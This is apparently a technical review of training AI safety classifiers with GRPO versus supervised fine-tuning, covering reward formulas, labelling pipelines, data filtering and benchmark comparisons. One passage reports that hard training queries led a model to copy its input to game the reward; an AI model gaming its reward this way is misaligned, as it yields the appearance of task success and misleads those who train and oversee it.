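The second output names the wrong category, but training still makes it more likely because its reward is above the group's average of 0.325. If the other three outputs had all been fully correct, its advantage would have been −1.73. A wrong verdict would get the same advantage in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between losing half a point and losing a whole one. The sizes of the rewards therefore matter only when a group contains more than two different reward values.

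When the responses in a group share a verdict but differ in category, the category term makes their rewards unequal, so the group still contributes to training. However, some of that training goes toward distinguishing categories, which doesn't matter to an operator who only needs to block or pass content.

Other developers multiply by the format score instead of subtracting a penalty. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, use

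R = R_format × (a × R_verdict + b × R_category), with a + b = 1

The verdict and category scores are each 1 or 0, and the gold category for safe content is "not applicable". The format score is 1, 0.5 or 0. An output with the wrong structure receives no reward, even if its verdict is correct. Because Li and colleagues had seen rollouts switch languages, repeat themselves and continue after the rationale had ended, they require a single language, check for repeated phrases, and halve the reward if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the rationale. They compute the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, so a and b affect the size of each update.

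*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a classifier for text and images, also multiplies the reward by a format score of 1 or 0. Before multiplication, half of the reward depends on the verdict on the user's prompt and half on the verdict on the chatbot's reply. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guard for AI agents that operate phone apps, gives a verdict +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, except that an "unsafe" verdict earns 0 at steps where it is unclear whether the agent's action commits the user to anything.

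### Meta's four-part reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues use a weighted sum that also covers the quality of the rationale:

R = a₁R_accuracy + a₂R_format + a₃R_length + a₄R_rubric

The weights add up to 1, and in their experiments each is 0.25. The four parts are:

- Accuracy: does the final verdict match the gold label?
- Format: are the rationale and the answer in the expected structure?
- Length: does the output fall within a target range? This is meant to stop the model from cutting its rationale down to a bare label.
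- Rubric: does the rationale follow the instructions, agree with the written policy and apply the criteria of the task correctly?

A program can calculate the first three. The rubric score comes from a judge model or human annotators. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the rationale compares the two profile images correctly. A judge model reintroduces the kind of learned reward that DeepSeek avoided when it trained R1-Zero. It also limits the number of rollouts, because it has to grade each one, often on several criteria. The reward for *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a family of safety models from Alibaba, similarly combines the correctness of the decision, its consistency with the written policy, and the quality of the reasoning.

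With equal weights, the verdict decides only a quarter of the total. If each part scores 0 or 1, a rollout with the wrong verdict but a valid format, a suitable length and an approved rationale gets 0.75, while one with the right verdict and a valid format, but a rationale that is too short and fails the rubric, gets 0.5. The first case may be rare, because a competent judge would probably mark down most rationales that lead to a wrong verdict. In GSPR, an output with the wrong verdict and the wrong category always gets 0.

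### From labels to a finished classifier

The pipeline begins with gold labels. At Meta, the people who write the rules first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold.

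Many developers of guard models use other language models to label their data. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a training set of conversations, each paired with a written policy. The median policy has four rules. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models are more reliable at that than at applying a long list. A conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule. Human annotators then reviewed 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6 percent of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85. This agreement is good for such a task, but on about 7 percent of these examples, training would reward a verdict that a human annotator considered wrong.

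Combining public datasets adds another source of error because their labels follow different standards. When Alibaba relabelled its collection for YuFeng-XGuard, the new label contradicted the original in about 10 percent of the data. Alibaba removed some of these examples and kept the rest.

The next step is to produce rationales for the model to imitate initially. For GSPR, Li and colleagues took 80 examples from each of 19 sets of rules, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the gold verdict and category for each example, and asked it to explain them rule by rule. They filtered the results with regular expressions, which search text for fixed patterns, and kept 1,383. Such a filter can catch malformed text but not bad arguments. Alibaba used a stronger model to check the labels and rationales that a first model had written. This can catch reasoning errors, although the two models may make the same mistakes.

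Developers then train the model on these rationales with SFT, a first stage often called a cold start. It teaches the model the output format and helps it produce enough correct rollouts for GRPO to reinforce. The size of this stage varies widely. GSPR used the 1,383 examples, and GuardReasoner-VL used 123,000. DynaGuard used 80,000, about a third with rationales and the rest with labels alone, so that the finished model can answer with or without reasoning. For *Yuvion LLM*, Alibaba first continued the model's pretraining on text about moderation rules, types of risk and evasive wording.

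Skipping SFT is possible but risky. When Liu, Lu and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a base model, its rationales became unstructured and sometimes went off topic. Too much SFT can also hurt, because the model sticks to the patterns it has copied and produces less varied responses for GRPO to compare.

Before starting GRPO, developers often run the model several times on each training example and sort the examples by how often it succeeds. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), which can rewrite risky queries as well as classify them, drops very easy queries, where all of the model's rewrites improve on the original, because they limit further progress. It also drops very hard queries, where none of the rewrites are an improvement, because they lead the model to copy the original query to game the reward. *DT-Guard* (2026) sends examples that the model always gets wrong back to SFT and uses those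 with mixed results for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

GRPO then runs on the chosen examples. Hoover and colleagues used 11,000 and searched for the best combination of learning rate, batch size and number of rollouts. Liu, Lu and colleagues left out the KL penalty and found that batch size strongly affected results. On one moderation task, R@P90 was 0.18 with a batch of 128, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048 or more. A team that tried only small batches could easily conclude that GRPO doesn't work for moderation.

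Finally, developers select a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. The training reward is a poor guide to this choice. In Meta's runs, the accuracy reward levelled off early while the rubric score kept rising. It is safer to compare checkpoints on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training, using the measure that matters in deployment, such as R@P90. The threshold for flagging content should also be chosen on a validation set, as it is at Meta. Choosing either on the test set will make the reported results overstate the classifier's performance.

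The pipeline can also run in a loop. For *Yuvion VL* (2026), a related family of models for images and text, Alibaba collects failures from tests and live use and generates new training examples from them.

### BLM-Guard: training on consistent failures

In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for ads on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. An ad can break the rules, for instance, by exaggerating how much money people will earn or by saying something that its pictures contradict. The classifier, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads selected frames and a transcript of the speech, then names a risk scenario, such as misleading marketing, and a specific type of violation.

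For the cold start, a 78-billion-parameter model wrote rationales containing a description of the ad, possible violations, an analysis of their causes and a verdict. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 5,000 examples. The loss covers the answer and includes a term that moves the rationale's wording closer to keywords for the correct scenario and violation type.

They then ran this model four times on each training example, with high randomness, and kept the examples it got wrong every time. To make the task even harder, they joined related prompts or risky pieces of transcript. Liu, Zhai and colleagues had selected examples the same way for GuardReasoner-VL, and had also joined pairs of examples, labelling the result harmful if either part was, so that the model would learn to find harmful content surrounded by harmless material.

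Choosing consistent failures seems to conflict with how GRPO works, because a group that is entirely wrong teaches the model nothing. But four failures do not show that the model can never succeed. If it gets an example right 10 percent of the time, it will fail four times in a row with a probability of 66 percent, and a later group of 8 rollouts will still contain a correct one 57 percent of the time. BLM-Guard's reward also gives partial credit, so rollouts can differ even if none is fully correct:

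r = r_rule + r_format + r_critique

The rule score is 1 if the scenario and the violation type are both right, 0.5 if only the scenario is right, and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the rationale and the answer are in their tags. For the critique, a guide model reads the rationale, the gold labels and the moderation guidelines. It draws up a list of principles for the case, such as causal clarity, gives each one a weight w, and scores the output 0, 0.5 or 1 on each:

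r_critique = Σ w × score

If the guide model gave causal clarity a weight of 0.6 and a score of 1, and risk attribution a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.5, the critique would add 0.8 to the reward. With correct labels and a valid format, the total reward would be 2.8.

The critique lets the reward adapt to each kind of violation, which a fixed checklist cannot do. But the guide model sees the gold labels, so if a label is wrong, the model may give high marks to a rationale that justifies the wrong label.

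Like DAPO, the training program skips groups whose rewards are all identical and samples more. The clip range also narrows during training, to allow large changes early and only small ones later. The paper's algorithm listing and formula give incompatible schedules for this narrowing. Halfway through a 100-step run, the range is half its original size under the listing but less than a millionth of it under the formula. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check which version the code uses.

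On Kuaishou's own test set, F1 for detecting risky ads was 0.867 after the cold start, 0.894 after GRPO with the rule-based reward, and 0.969 after GRPO with both the rule-based reward and the critique. This comparison doesn't test the choice of hard examples, since Yang and colleagues report no run with a different selection. One column of their results gives 98.6 percent accuracy on ads with no risk, but another gives 78.1 percent recall for non-risky ads, so the classifier could be flagging anywhere from 1 to 22 percent of harmless ads.

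### Disagreement filtering

Liu, Lu and colleagues recommend almost the opposite selection, which they call disagreement filtering. They sampled six answers to each training example, two at each of three levels of randomness. If all six verdicts were right, they called the example easy, and if all six were wrong, they called it hard. The rest were disagreement examples. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on different subsets:

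| Training examples | Number | F1 (interval) | PRAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked about as well as training on the full set. F1 differs by only 0.01 and the intervals almost coincide, which doesn't show that the smaller set is better. The gain in PRAUC is larger, but it has no interval. Even a tie would be useful, because it would mean that most of the expert labels added little to GRPO training.

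The result for easy examples is clearer, since training on them alone gave an F1 of 0.79, well below the other subsets. This fits how GRPO works, because easy examples mostly produce groups with identical verdicts. They can still teach the model something. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on an example will give six correct verdicts in 53 percent of groups, so an example it gets entirely right in one group may produce a mistake in a later one.

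Removing only the hard examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86 and PRAUC from 0.85 to 0.84, so the results don't support the claim by Liu, Lu and colleagues that removing hard examples consistently improves performance. The run on disagreement examples scored higher, but it left out the easy examples too, so it can't show which removal helped.

The subset sizes do not add up either. The study reports 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples, which total 703, but it gives the total as 677. The disagreement and easy examples should total 627, but the table lists 601. Both reported totals would be right if there were 35 disagreement examples or 540 easy ones. The mistake may be a simple slip, but it leaves some doubt about how many examples the best run used.

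Neither study settles whether to keep the examples that a model always gets wrong. Some are difficult cases that the classifier most needs to learn, and others have the wrong gold label. If 5 percent of Meta's 677 labels were wrong, about 34 examples would be mislabelled, and many of them would be among the 76 "hard" ones because a competent model's correct answers would be marked wrong. A human reviewer could separate the two kinds, and checking 76 examples takes far less time than labelling several hundred new ones.

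## How much better than supervised fine-tuning are the results?

GRPO's reported gains over SFT range from large to negative. It seems to help most when a team has only a few hundred carefully labelled examples and lets the classifier reason before giving its verdict. After SFT on millions of examples, it adds about one point of F1, and in one 2026 comparison it made four of twelve models less accurate. Most of these experiments changed something besides the training method, so the size of any advantage is hard to determine.

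### Meta's three moderation tasks

Liu, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images, on three moderation tasks from Meta's products. They compared SFT alone, GRPO alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. They used up to tens of thousands of examples for SFT, but for GRPO they used only 661 on the first task and 200 on the third.

GRPO alone often matched or beat SFT with tens of thousands of training examples. Adding GRPO after SFT on a few thousand examples typically raised recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) by 5 to 15 points. This gain shrank as the SFT data grew, and eventually levelled off.

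Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the lack of variety in a model's answers after heavy SFT. The gain may also shrink because a better-trained model has fewer mistakes left to correct. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

On the second task, a single answer was correct 72 percent of the time after SFT and 82 percent after GRPO. A majority vote over 32 answers per post was correct 77 percent of the time after SFT and 83 percent after GRPO. Voting with the SFT model would therefore recover about half of GRPO's ten-point gain, but it requires generating 32 answers per post instead of one. GRPO works partly by making the model give on its first attempt the answer it would already have given most often.

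### The claim of 10 to 100 times better data efficiency

Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs 10 to 100 times less data than SFT. The factor of 10 comes from the comparison above, in which the examples differed in quality as well as number. GRPO used high-quality examples sampled in the same way as the ground-truth set that defines the standard for each task, so they resembled that set in the kinds of posts they contained and in how carefully reviewers had labelled them.

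Liu, Lu and colleagues don't say where the SFT labels came from. But at 300 expert labels a week, about Meta's pace, 20,000 would take more than a year, so many of the SFT labels probably came from a cheaper and less accurate source. If so, SFT on the 661 good examples might also have competed well with SFT on the large set, but the researchers describe no such run. The gain of 5 to 15 points could likewise come at least partly from the data rather than the method, because the GRPO stage also added new expert examples. Continuing SFT on those examples would have been a fairer control.

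GRPO also got more information from each example, because the reward included a judge's rubric score for the rationale. On the first task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an F1 of 0.47 when the reward covered only accuracy and format, and 0.60 when it also covered length and the rubric score. The intervals overlap (0.40–0.55 and 0.50–0.70), but a second model improved by a similar amount, from 0.49 to 0.61. Some of GRPO's performance in this study may therefore come from the judge's feedback, which ordinary SFT does not use.

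The factor of 100 has weaker support. Liu, Lu and colleagues multiply the earlier factor of 10 by a saving of about 11 times from the filtering experiment, where training on the 61 disagreement examples produced about as good a classifier as training on the full set of 677. However, the filtering experiment used a different base model, Qwen3 8B, and its results table contains only GRPO runs. On the same task, the same Qwen3 model with the full reward reached an F1 of 0.61 in the reward experiment and 0.87 in the filtering experiment, so the test data or some other setting must have differed. It is therefore unsafe to multiply savings from separate experiments like these.

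Disagreement filtering could still save a lot of labelling. Finding the disagreement examples doesn't require gold labels, only a check of whether the model's six verdicts agree. A team could run the model on unlabelled posts and send reviewers only those with conflicting verdicts, which made up about 9 percent of Meta's data.

### YuFeng-XGuard: the same 2 million examples

Alibaba controlled the data much better in its test for *YuFeng-XGuard*. It trained one model with SFT on 2 million examples, and another with the same SFT followed by GRPO on the same data. It then tested both models in two modes, with the verdict before the explanation and with the explanation before the verdict. The F1 scores were:

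| Test data | SFT, verdict first | GRPO, verdict first | SFT, reasoning first | GRPO, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 79.75 | 78.39 | 79.84 |
| Responses | 80.63 | 80.58 | 78.34 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 76.46 | 74.19 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 78.21 | 76.42 | 78.55 |
| Attack prompts | 93.66 | 93.79 | 92.47 | 94.09 |
| Attack responses | 83.79 | 83.86 | 82.10 | 83.55 |
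| Safe-completion prompts | 89.32 | 89.91 | 88.58 | 90.53 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.87 | 54.93 | 53.17 | 54.76 |
| Average | 79.32 | 79.69 | 77.96 | 80.19 |

When the model reasoned first, GRPO raised F1 on all eight tests, by 2.2 points on average and by 5.2 on multilingual prompts. The average gain was only 0.4 points when the model gave its verdict first, and two of the eight scores fell slightly.

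An operator would gain less than the 2.2 points suggest. Alibaba's SFT examples all put the label before the explanation, so the SFT model was not used to reasoning first, and doing so lowered its average by 1.4 points. An operator with only that model would have had it give the label first. With each model in its better mode, GRPO's advantage is 0.9 points (80.19 against 79.32), and multilingual prompts account for nearly half of it. Alibaba gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise. The GRPO model also trained for longer, and the comparison includes no SFT model given the same amount of extra training.

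Alibaba released a model trained on its full dataset with SFT only, because it wanted a verdict in the first token for speed and GRPO had brought no decisive benefit in that mode. The figures support this choice for a fast filter. Alibaba considers GRPO valuable for audits, where it is acceptable for the model to take longer and reason before answering.

### Other comparisons on safety data from 2026

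*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a reasoning classifier for text, images, video and audio, is a favorable case for GRPO. Its final GRPO models detected harmful prompts and replies better than the SFT versions they started from, and a reward for concise correct answers cut their outputs to about 177 tokens on average. BLM-Guard, the classifier for short-video ads, also improved when GRPO followed SFT.

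The least favorable results come from Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*. Their classifier reads a patient's profile and a prescription, decides whether the prescription is safe for that patient, and marks which of 17 risks apply. They first fine-tuned twelve base models on rationales from a DeepSeek model. From each SFT checkpoint they then trained two separate versions. One had GRPO. The other had one more epoch of SFT on reorganized rationales, which set out the evidence on each risk before flagging it. The accuracy on 729 test cases, all involving drugs that were absent from training, was:

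| Base model | SFT | SFT, then reorganized SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 94.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.8 | 94.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 | 91.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 87.0 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90.0 | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 79.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 91.2 | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
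| Llama-Guard-7B | 91.2 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.5 | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 86.4 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| Average | 89.6 | 91.9 | 89.3 |

GRPO improved eight models and made four worse, and the average fell slightly. The reorganized SFT raised the average by 2.3 points and beat GRPO on eight of the twelve models. With 729 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so many individual differences are uncertain. ShieldGemma-2B's ten-point drop is well outside that margin and came from many more false alarms. Khosravi and colleagues had added about 1,000 hard cases for the GRPO stage, so it did not lack data.

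These results are evidence against one version of GRPO more than against the method in general. Khosravi and colleagues set the reward weights by hand, used the same weights for all twelve models, and penalized missed unsafe cases most heavily. A reward tuned to each model might have avoided the worst results. GRPO also did well on the hazards they most wanted it to catch, which take several steps to work out, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic risky. F1 for allergies and adverse reactions rose on every model, by 2 to 25 points.

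The results for *MobileGrail*, the guard for phone agents, help explain why GRPO's effect varies so much. On a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised the share of violations blocked from 71.4 to 76.2 percent and the share of harmless tasks interrupted from 14.3 to 15.7 percent. On a 1.6-billion-parameter LFM model, it lowered both, with violations blocked falling from 59.3 to 58.3 percent and harmless tasks interrupted from 24.3 to 16.2 percent.

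The Qwen model had already learned from SFT to allow nearly every harmless step. In 90 percent of its groups for such steps, every rollout ended in "allow", and only 8 percent of the groups had the unequal rewards that GRPO needs to learn. For steps at which a violation takes place, 96 percent of the groups had unequal rewards. GRPO improved each model where it still made mistakes after SFT. This fits the simpler explanation for Meta's shrinking gains, that more SFT leaves fewer errors for GRPO to correct.

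*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) tried GRPO without human labels on hateful and propagandistic memes. This raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, by 1.5 percent on a four-category dataset but lowered performance on a two-category one. The study attributes the drop to a mismatch between the training and test data and to bias from relying on the majority vote. This vote measures whether the model's answers agree with each other, so it can reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

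### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out that published comparisons of guard models change several factors at once, including the base model, the training data and the form of the output. For a comparison of GRPO with SFT, five things matter most:

- Access to rationales. If the GRPO model reasons and the SFT model gives only a label, the result mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning. But SFT on rationales alone may be too weak a baseline, since Na found that label-only SFT did as well or better. A thorough study would include both.
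- Training data. Both methods need the same examples with the same labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) keeps the data for its SFT and GRPO stages strictly separate. This is reasonable practice, but it means that the final model has seen more data than the SFT checkpoint.
- Base model. The two versions should start from the same weights and train the same parts of the model, whether that is all of it or a small adapter.
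- Compute. GRPO uses each label many times, and its results depend on how many. On Meta's first task, performance rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts per example to 0.65 with 64. The SFT model should get a comparable budget, for instance to search for better settings.
- Threshold. A fixed threshold can favor one model over the other. Alibaba used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. It would be fairer to choose a threshold for each model on validation data, or to report R@P90, as Meta did.

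### Two matched controls from outside safety

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such a control in *CEDAR-GRPO*. They studied abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. Their SFT and GRPO runs used the same 1,920 training and 480 validation examples, base models, adapter set-up and output format. Many of the examples had no full rationale, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash each problem with its correct answer and had it write one. They kept only the rationales that were in the right format and ended in the right answer.

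They tested the models on eleven tasks that were not in the training data. Compared with the untrained base models, SFT lowered the average score by 0.4 points for both models, while GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone raised it by 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Much of this gain comes from one task, finding the culprit in a murder story, on which the DeepSeek model's score rose from 26.4 to 56.4 percent. Without that task, GRPO's average gain would be 4.4 points for the Qwen model and only 1.1 for the DeepSeek model, still better than SFT in both cases.

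One difference remains after this control, because the SFT models learned from another model's rationales while the GRPO models learned from their own. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, removed that difference with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model answers each problem many times, a program keeps the correct answers, and SFT trains the model on those. Chaudhry compared this method with GRPO on counting problems, using the same base model, problems and answer checker, and ran each version three times. Chaudhry also searched over 27 runs for the best rejection-sampling settings, but used a single GRPO recipe from earlier work.

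With 19,200 sampled answers for each method, GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8.4 points after training on easy problems and by 9.2 points after training on a mixture. On a selected set of 73 problems, where GRPO had more samples, it led by 10.9 points. Repeating the rejection sampling over three rounds, with new answers from the updated model, narrowed that lead by 3.2 points. The rest may come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards, or from its fresh samples at each of 300 steps. As on Meta's second task, GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. The untrained model could already solve 98 percent of 100 problems when given 64 attempts at each, slightly more than the GRPO models.

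Neither Meta nor Alibaba reports a control of this kind. To run one, a team would fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the classifier's own correct rationales for a set of labelled posts, then compare its R@P90 with that of a copy trained with GRPO on the same posts. GRPO's lead might be larger or smaller than in the counting problems, because with only two possible verdicts both methods would reinforce lucky guesses more often.

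## Why might GRPO balance precision and recall better?

Some developers use GRPO because their classifier flags too much harmless content after SFT. GRPO could help in several ways, and the best supported is that it makes a reasoning classifier reach the right verdict more consistently. But part of the reported improvement may come from flagging less often, which an operator could also achieve by moving the threshold.

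### Over-flagging after SFT

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* describes GuardAdvisor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that labels a user's prompt harmful or harmless and then explains the label. As the team added SFT data, the model caught more harmful prompts but also flagged more harmless ones, so its average accuracy barely changed. The team then added a GRPO stage, using some harmless datasets that the model had not seen during SFT. The error rates were:

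| Training | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO with one new harmless dataset | 24.8% | 4.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO with seven new harmless datasets | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 4.9% | 14.1% |

These figures overstate the wrong verdicts somewhat, because an answer also counts as an error if its explanation doesn't fit its label.

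On the test set of 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless prompts, the final model's precision works out to 90 percent, up from 63 percent after SFT, while recall fell from 98 to 86 percent. F1, the usual measure of balance between the two, rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but the number of missed harmful prompts also rose, from about 70 to 430.

The choice of data had a large effect, with false alarm rates ranging from 5 to 25 percent across the three GRPO runs. When the harmless examples in the GRPO stage resembled those used for SFT, the model earned almost perfect rewards in training but then did worse on harmless prompts in testing. No reported run continued SFT on the new data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from GRPO itself.

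GRPO doesn't always reduce false alarms. In the prescription-checking experiments by Khosravi and colleagues, it reduced misses but raised false alarms on seven of the twelve models. The worst case was ShieldGemma-2B, whose false-alarm rate rose from 15.4 to 40.1 percent. Three models improved on both measures, one had fewer false alarms but more misses, and one hardly changed. The reward in those experiments penalized misses most heavily, which may explain why most models traded fewer misses for more false alarms.

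### Does SFT spend too much of its training on the rationale?

A rationale is much longer than a verdict, so most of the SFT loss comes from the rationale's wording. When the rationale comes first, it usually reveals the verdict, so the verdict is easy to predict and contributes almost nothing to the loss. With GRPO, a response with the wrong verdict earns no accuracy reward, even if its rationale is well written.

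If this were the main problem, removing the rationales from SFT should help. In Na's comparison, it helped T5 but not the Llama model. Na gives the T5 result less weight because T5 may have particular trouble continuing from its own imperfect text.

Khosravi and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation. Training on their reorganized rationales, which put the evidence before the flags, reduced false alarms on nine of the twelve models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the false-alarm rate fell from 16.0 to 9.7 percent. In control runs, another epoch on the original rationales left false alarms about the same. The content and order of a rationale therefore seem to matter more than its share of the loss. A diluted loss also does not explain why a model would produce false alarms rather than misses.

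### Does GRPO correct mistakes that SFT never sees?

SFT trains the model to continue text that is correct so far, but in use the model has to continue its own text, which may already contain a mistake. If it misreads a joke as a threat in its second sentence, SFT has given it no practice in recovering, and the SFT loss doesn't discourage the misreading. GRPO samples rationales that contain such mistakes and makes them less likely when they end in the wrong verdict.

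This advantage disappears for a one-token classifier with two labels. The two probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "safe" lowers that of "unsafe" by the same amount. SFT on the correct label therefore already penalizes the wrong one.

GuardAdvisor gives its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label. Learning to avoid bad reasoning therefore cannot account for the drop in false alarms.

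For models that reason first, the idea fits GRPO's lead over rejection sampling in Chaudhry's counting experiments, though GRPO's fresh samples could also explain part of that lead. A more direct test for a safety classifier would be to train two copies with GRPO on the same posts, setting all negative advantages to zero in one of them. If the copy trained without negative advantages raised more false alarms at the same recall, that would suggest the penalties were improving precision.

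### Do borderline cases count for more?

GRPO weights each input by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts, so training concentrates on inputs that the model classifies correctly about half the time. This might place the boundary between safe and unsafe more accurately.

SFT also gives little weight to easy inputs, though. For a one-token classifier, the two methods can be compared by how strongly they push up the log-odds of the gold label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the probability of that label:

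| Probability of the gold label | SFT: 1 − p | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) | GRPO without standard-deviation scaling: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the push from SFT falls by 90 percent and the push from GRPO by 56 percent. SFT therefore gives less weight to easy inputs than GRPO does. The two methods differ more at p = 0.05, where the model is confidently wrong and SFT pushes hardest. That strong push helps if the gold label is right but does damage if the label is wrong. GRPO's weaker push could protect a classifier from mislabelled examples, but it would also correct confident false alarms more slowly.

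Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested different weights. They trained a model that could solve only 2.5 percent of a set of arithmetic puzzles. With extra weight on the hardest inputs, it reached about 80 percent, against 74 percent with GRPO's weights. The choice of weights made no notable difference in two other experiments, which started from models that SFT had already brought to 30 or 40 percent on mathematics problems. A safety classifier usually starts GRPO with much higher accuracy, so the exact weights probably matter little. GuardAdvisor's false alarms fell even without standard-deviation scaling, so the square root isn't essential.

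The weights could still affect the balance of errors indirectly. They treat safe and unsafe inputs alike, but after SFT a model may be unsure about far more of one kind than the other. GuardAdvisor's SFT model caught almost every harmful prompt and flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. Its groups for harmful prompts were probably often unanimous. If so, most of the updates came from harmless prompts and pushed the model towards "harmless". In such cases, GRPO would shift the balance away from the more common error. Continued SFT on the same examples would probably do the same, since its loss is also largest where the model is wrong.

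### Does GRPO make good reasoning more consistent?

A reasoning classifier can reach different verdicts on the same post, depending on the rationale it writes. GRPO may improve the classifier by making rationales that lead to the right verdict more likely. On Meta's second task, GRPO raised the accuracy of a single answer from 72 to 82 percent. After training, a majority vote over 32 answers was only slightly more accurate, at 83 percent.

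Liu, Lu and colleagues also measured best-of-N, or pass@N, which is the share of posts on which at least one of N answers is right. GRPO moved the model's accuracy closer to the SFT model's best-of-N score. They conclude that GRPO mainly improves how the model selects among answers it could already produce, and they treat the SFT model's score as a loose upper limit on what GRPO can add.

GRPO did more than make the model give its usual answer more consistently. Majority voting already gave the SFT model 77 percent accuracy, and greater consistency alone would not have raised that figure. After GRPO, majority-vote accuracy was 83 percent, so the majority answer changed from wrong to right on a net 6 percent of posts. GRPO must have strengthened some rationales that had been in the minority, or produced new ones.

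Best-of-N can't show which of these happened, because the classifier has only two verdicts. If a model gets a post right on 10 percent of its attempts, it has a 97 percent chance of at least one correct verdict in 32. Random guessing would also almost always produce at least one. Staying below the best-of-N limit is therefore only weak evidence against new ability.

Selection also requires rationales that lead to different verdicts. When Na resampled the rationales of a GuardReasoner model trained without GRPO and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5 percent of inputs. The model's confidence that the content was harmful, measured by probing its internal activations, was about the same near the start of the rationale as at the verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found similar stability in GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained with reinforcement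 learning. Resampling changed 2.5 percent of its verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images. So on standard benchmarks, better selection might correct only a few percent of verdicts. Selection seems to have had more room to help on Meta's task, since voting alone raised the SFT model's accuracy by 5 points.

### Selection or new ability

Researchers have argued about the same question for reasoning models. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely but doesn't add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs can. *AGPO* (2026), which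 applies RLVR to search-ad relevance at the Chinese retailer JD.com, accepts this view and tries to raise first-attempt accuracy without losing the rarer correct solutions.

Later work found that training also adds some new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but lost the ability to solve other problems that the base model could solve. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 reasoning-related features inside the model that had no measurable role early in training but did by the end. Training had only amplified most of the others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning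 Boundary* (2026) recommends tracking the solutions that training loses, and setting separate goals for preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones.

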